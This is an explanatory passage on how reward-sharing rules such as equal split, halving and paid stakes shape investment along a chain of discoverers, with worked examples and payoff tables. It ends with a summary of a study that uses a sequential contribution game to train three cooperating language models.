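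The balloon team's rule of halving rewards also works well here. Half the value of each success goes to the person who achieved it, a quarter to the person before, an eighth to the person before that, and so on, and Hugo keeps whatever is left.

| Rule | Hugo invests | Each follower invests | Hugo's expected payoff | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-best | 0.111 | 0.111 | | 1.185 |
| Equal split | 0.088 | 0.088 | 1.141 | 1.183 |
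| Halving | 0.099 | 0.037 | 1.161 | 1.176 |
| Fixed fraction of 0.44 | 0.099 | 0.026 | 1.162 | 1.172 |
| Hugo keeps everything | 0.088 | 0 | 1.141 | 1.141 |

Halving gives Hugo almost as much as his best rule, gives his followers more, and doesn't require him to know the success rate. A follower's immediate reward for success is only slightly larger than under the fixed fraction (0.50 instead of 0.44), but followers also gain if the people after them succeed. With a success rate proportional to √*x*, halving gives Hugo exactly as much as the best fixed fraction. With other success rates, a different share might suit him better.

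### Investments paid from the chain's own value

So far, everyone has been able to invest their own money. Gudmundsson and colleagues also consider people who have only what the chain has paid them. Hugo can draw on his original 1, but Ida needs a stake before she can invest, and it has to come from value that already exists.

Ida may keep whatever part of the stake she doesn't invest, and nobody can take the stake back if she fails, so success increases her reward by less. In the example, the best rule of this kind gives each newcomer a stake of 0.072 and raises their total reward to 0.94 if they succeed. Success is therefore worth 0.87 more than failure, compared with 1 under equal split, and each newcomer chooses to invest the whole stake.

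Hugo has no such constraint, so the planner now wants him to invest more than the others, 0.082 compared with 0.072. Welfare is 1.180. The difference between Hugo and the others matters very little in this example, since welfare would be only about 0.0001 lower if everyone invested 0.079.

The bigger change is in who gains, as Hugo's expected payoff falls from 1.141 under equal split to 1.128 and a newcomer's rises from 0.141 to 0.184. The newcomer's payoff rises because the stake is a gift, so a newcomer who fails no longer loses anything. *Sharing the proceeds from a hierarchical venture when agents have needs* (2026) adds a similar protection to the rules for hierarchies by taking people's needs into account before any surplus moves up the line.

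The planner also loses the main practical advantage of equal split, which is not needing to know the success rate. The right stake depends on how much people should invest, and that depends on the success rate. People can't invest enough if the stake is too small, and any money above the right stake does nothing to encourage success.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The model assumes that every step is equally difficult, but the first step of a research programme is often the hardest. Suppose each person either makes an attempt or doesn't. Hugo's attempt costs 0.30 and succeeds a quarter of the time, while every later attempt costs 0.05 and succeeds half the time. Once Hugo succeeds, the rest of the chain is worth 1.90, so his attempt has an expected benefit of 0.475, and a planner would want him to make it. Under equal split, however, he receives only 1 if he succeeds, so his expected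 reward is 0.25. This is less than the 0.30 cost, and he doesn't start.

If he kept half the value of every later success, his own success would bring him 1.50. His attempt would then be worth 0.375 on average, and he would go ahead. His followers would still gain by continuing, because half the value of a success is worth 0.25 on average and an attempt costs 0.05. When the first step is hard, a planner may therefore prefer a rule similar to the one a selfish initiator would choose.

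The value of a step may also vary. Suppose Hugo's first success creates only 0.20 and every later success creates 1, as might happen when basic research leads to profitable products. If each person receives the value of their own step, Hugo invests 0.007. But his success is worth 0.38 to the group because it lets the others start, so he should invest about 0.021. This problem appears only if the value rises at some point in the chain. If it stayed at 0.20 throughout, equal split would again be the best a planner could do without fees.

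People who dislike risk invest less than the model predicts. Under equal split, Ida loses her investment of 0.088 in 77% of cases. If she has savings of 0.50 and her satisfaction grows with the logarithm of her money, a loss hurts her more than an equal gain pleases her, and she would invest only about 0.043. Receiving a stake in advance would reduce this effect, because failure would cost her less of her own money. Gudmundsson and colleagues introduce stakes for people who lack money, but stakes may also help people who are merely cautious.

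The proof that equal investments are best rests on the more technical assumption that the expected reward needed to support investments rises at an increasing rate as they grow. Gudmundsson and colleagues construct a success rate that violates this assumption. In their example, one rule leads the initiator to invest 0.75 and everyone else 0.25. Equal investments of about 0.42 would create the same expected value at a lower cost, but no rule can support them.

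Each success in the model also brings in exactly one new person, whereas someone in the balloon search could recruit dozens. The model therefore fits a line of discoveries better than a recruitment drive. In one respect, equal split would suit recruitment better than halving does, because an imaginary recruit brings in no value, so a person who invented one would collect nothing.

### A game among language models

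*Everyone Contributes!* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) applies a sequential game with a threshold to three language models that work on the same task in turn. Each model receives either the previous model's output or all the earlier outputs, and the last output is the group's answer. A model's reward rises with the quality of the result and falls with the cost of its work, with a bonus for building on the previous contribution and a penalty if the group misses the threshold. In an example with contributions between 0 and 1, backward induction shows that the three models should contribute 0.267, 1 and 1. The first contributes least partly because it has no predecessor and so can't earn the bonus. With stronger rewards and penalties, all three contribute the maximum in theory. In tests where each model received only the previous output, training with these rewards raised accuracy on school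 mathematics problems from 79% to 93%. But the training adjusts settings such as the length and randomness of each model's output, so the improvement doesn't show that the models were free riding before. Accuracy also depended on the order of the models. On a general knowledge test, it was 48% or 56% when the smallest model went last and at least 74% in every other order.
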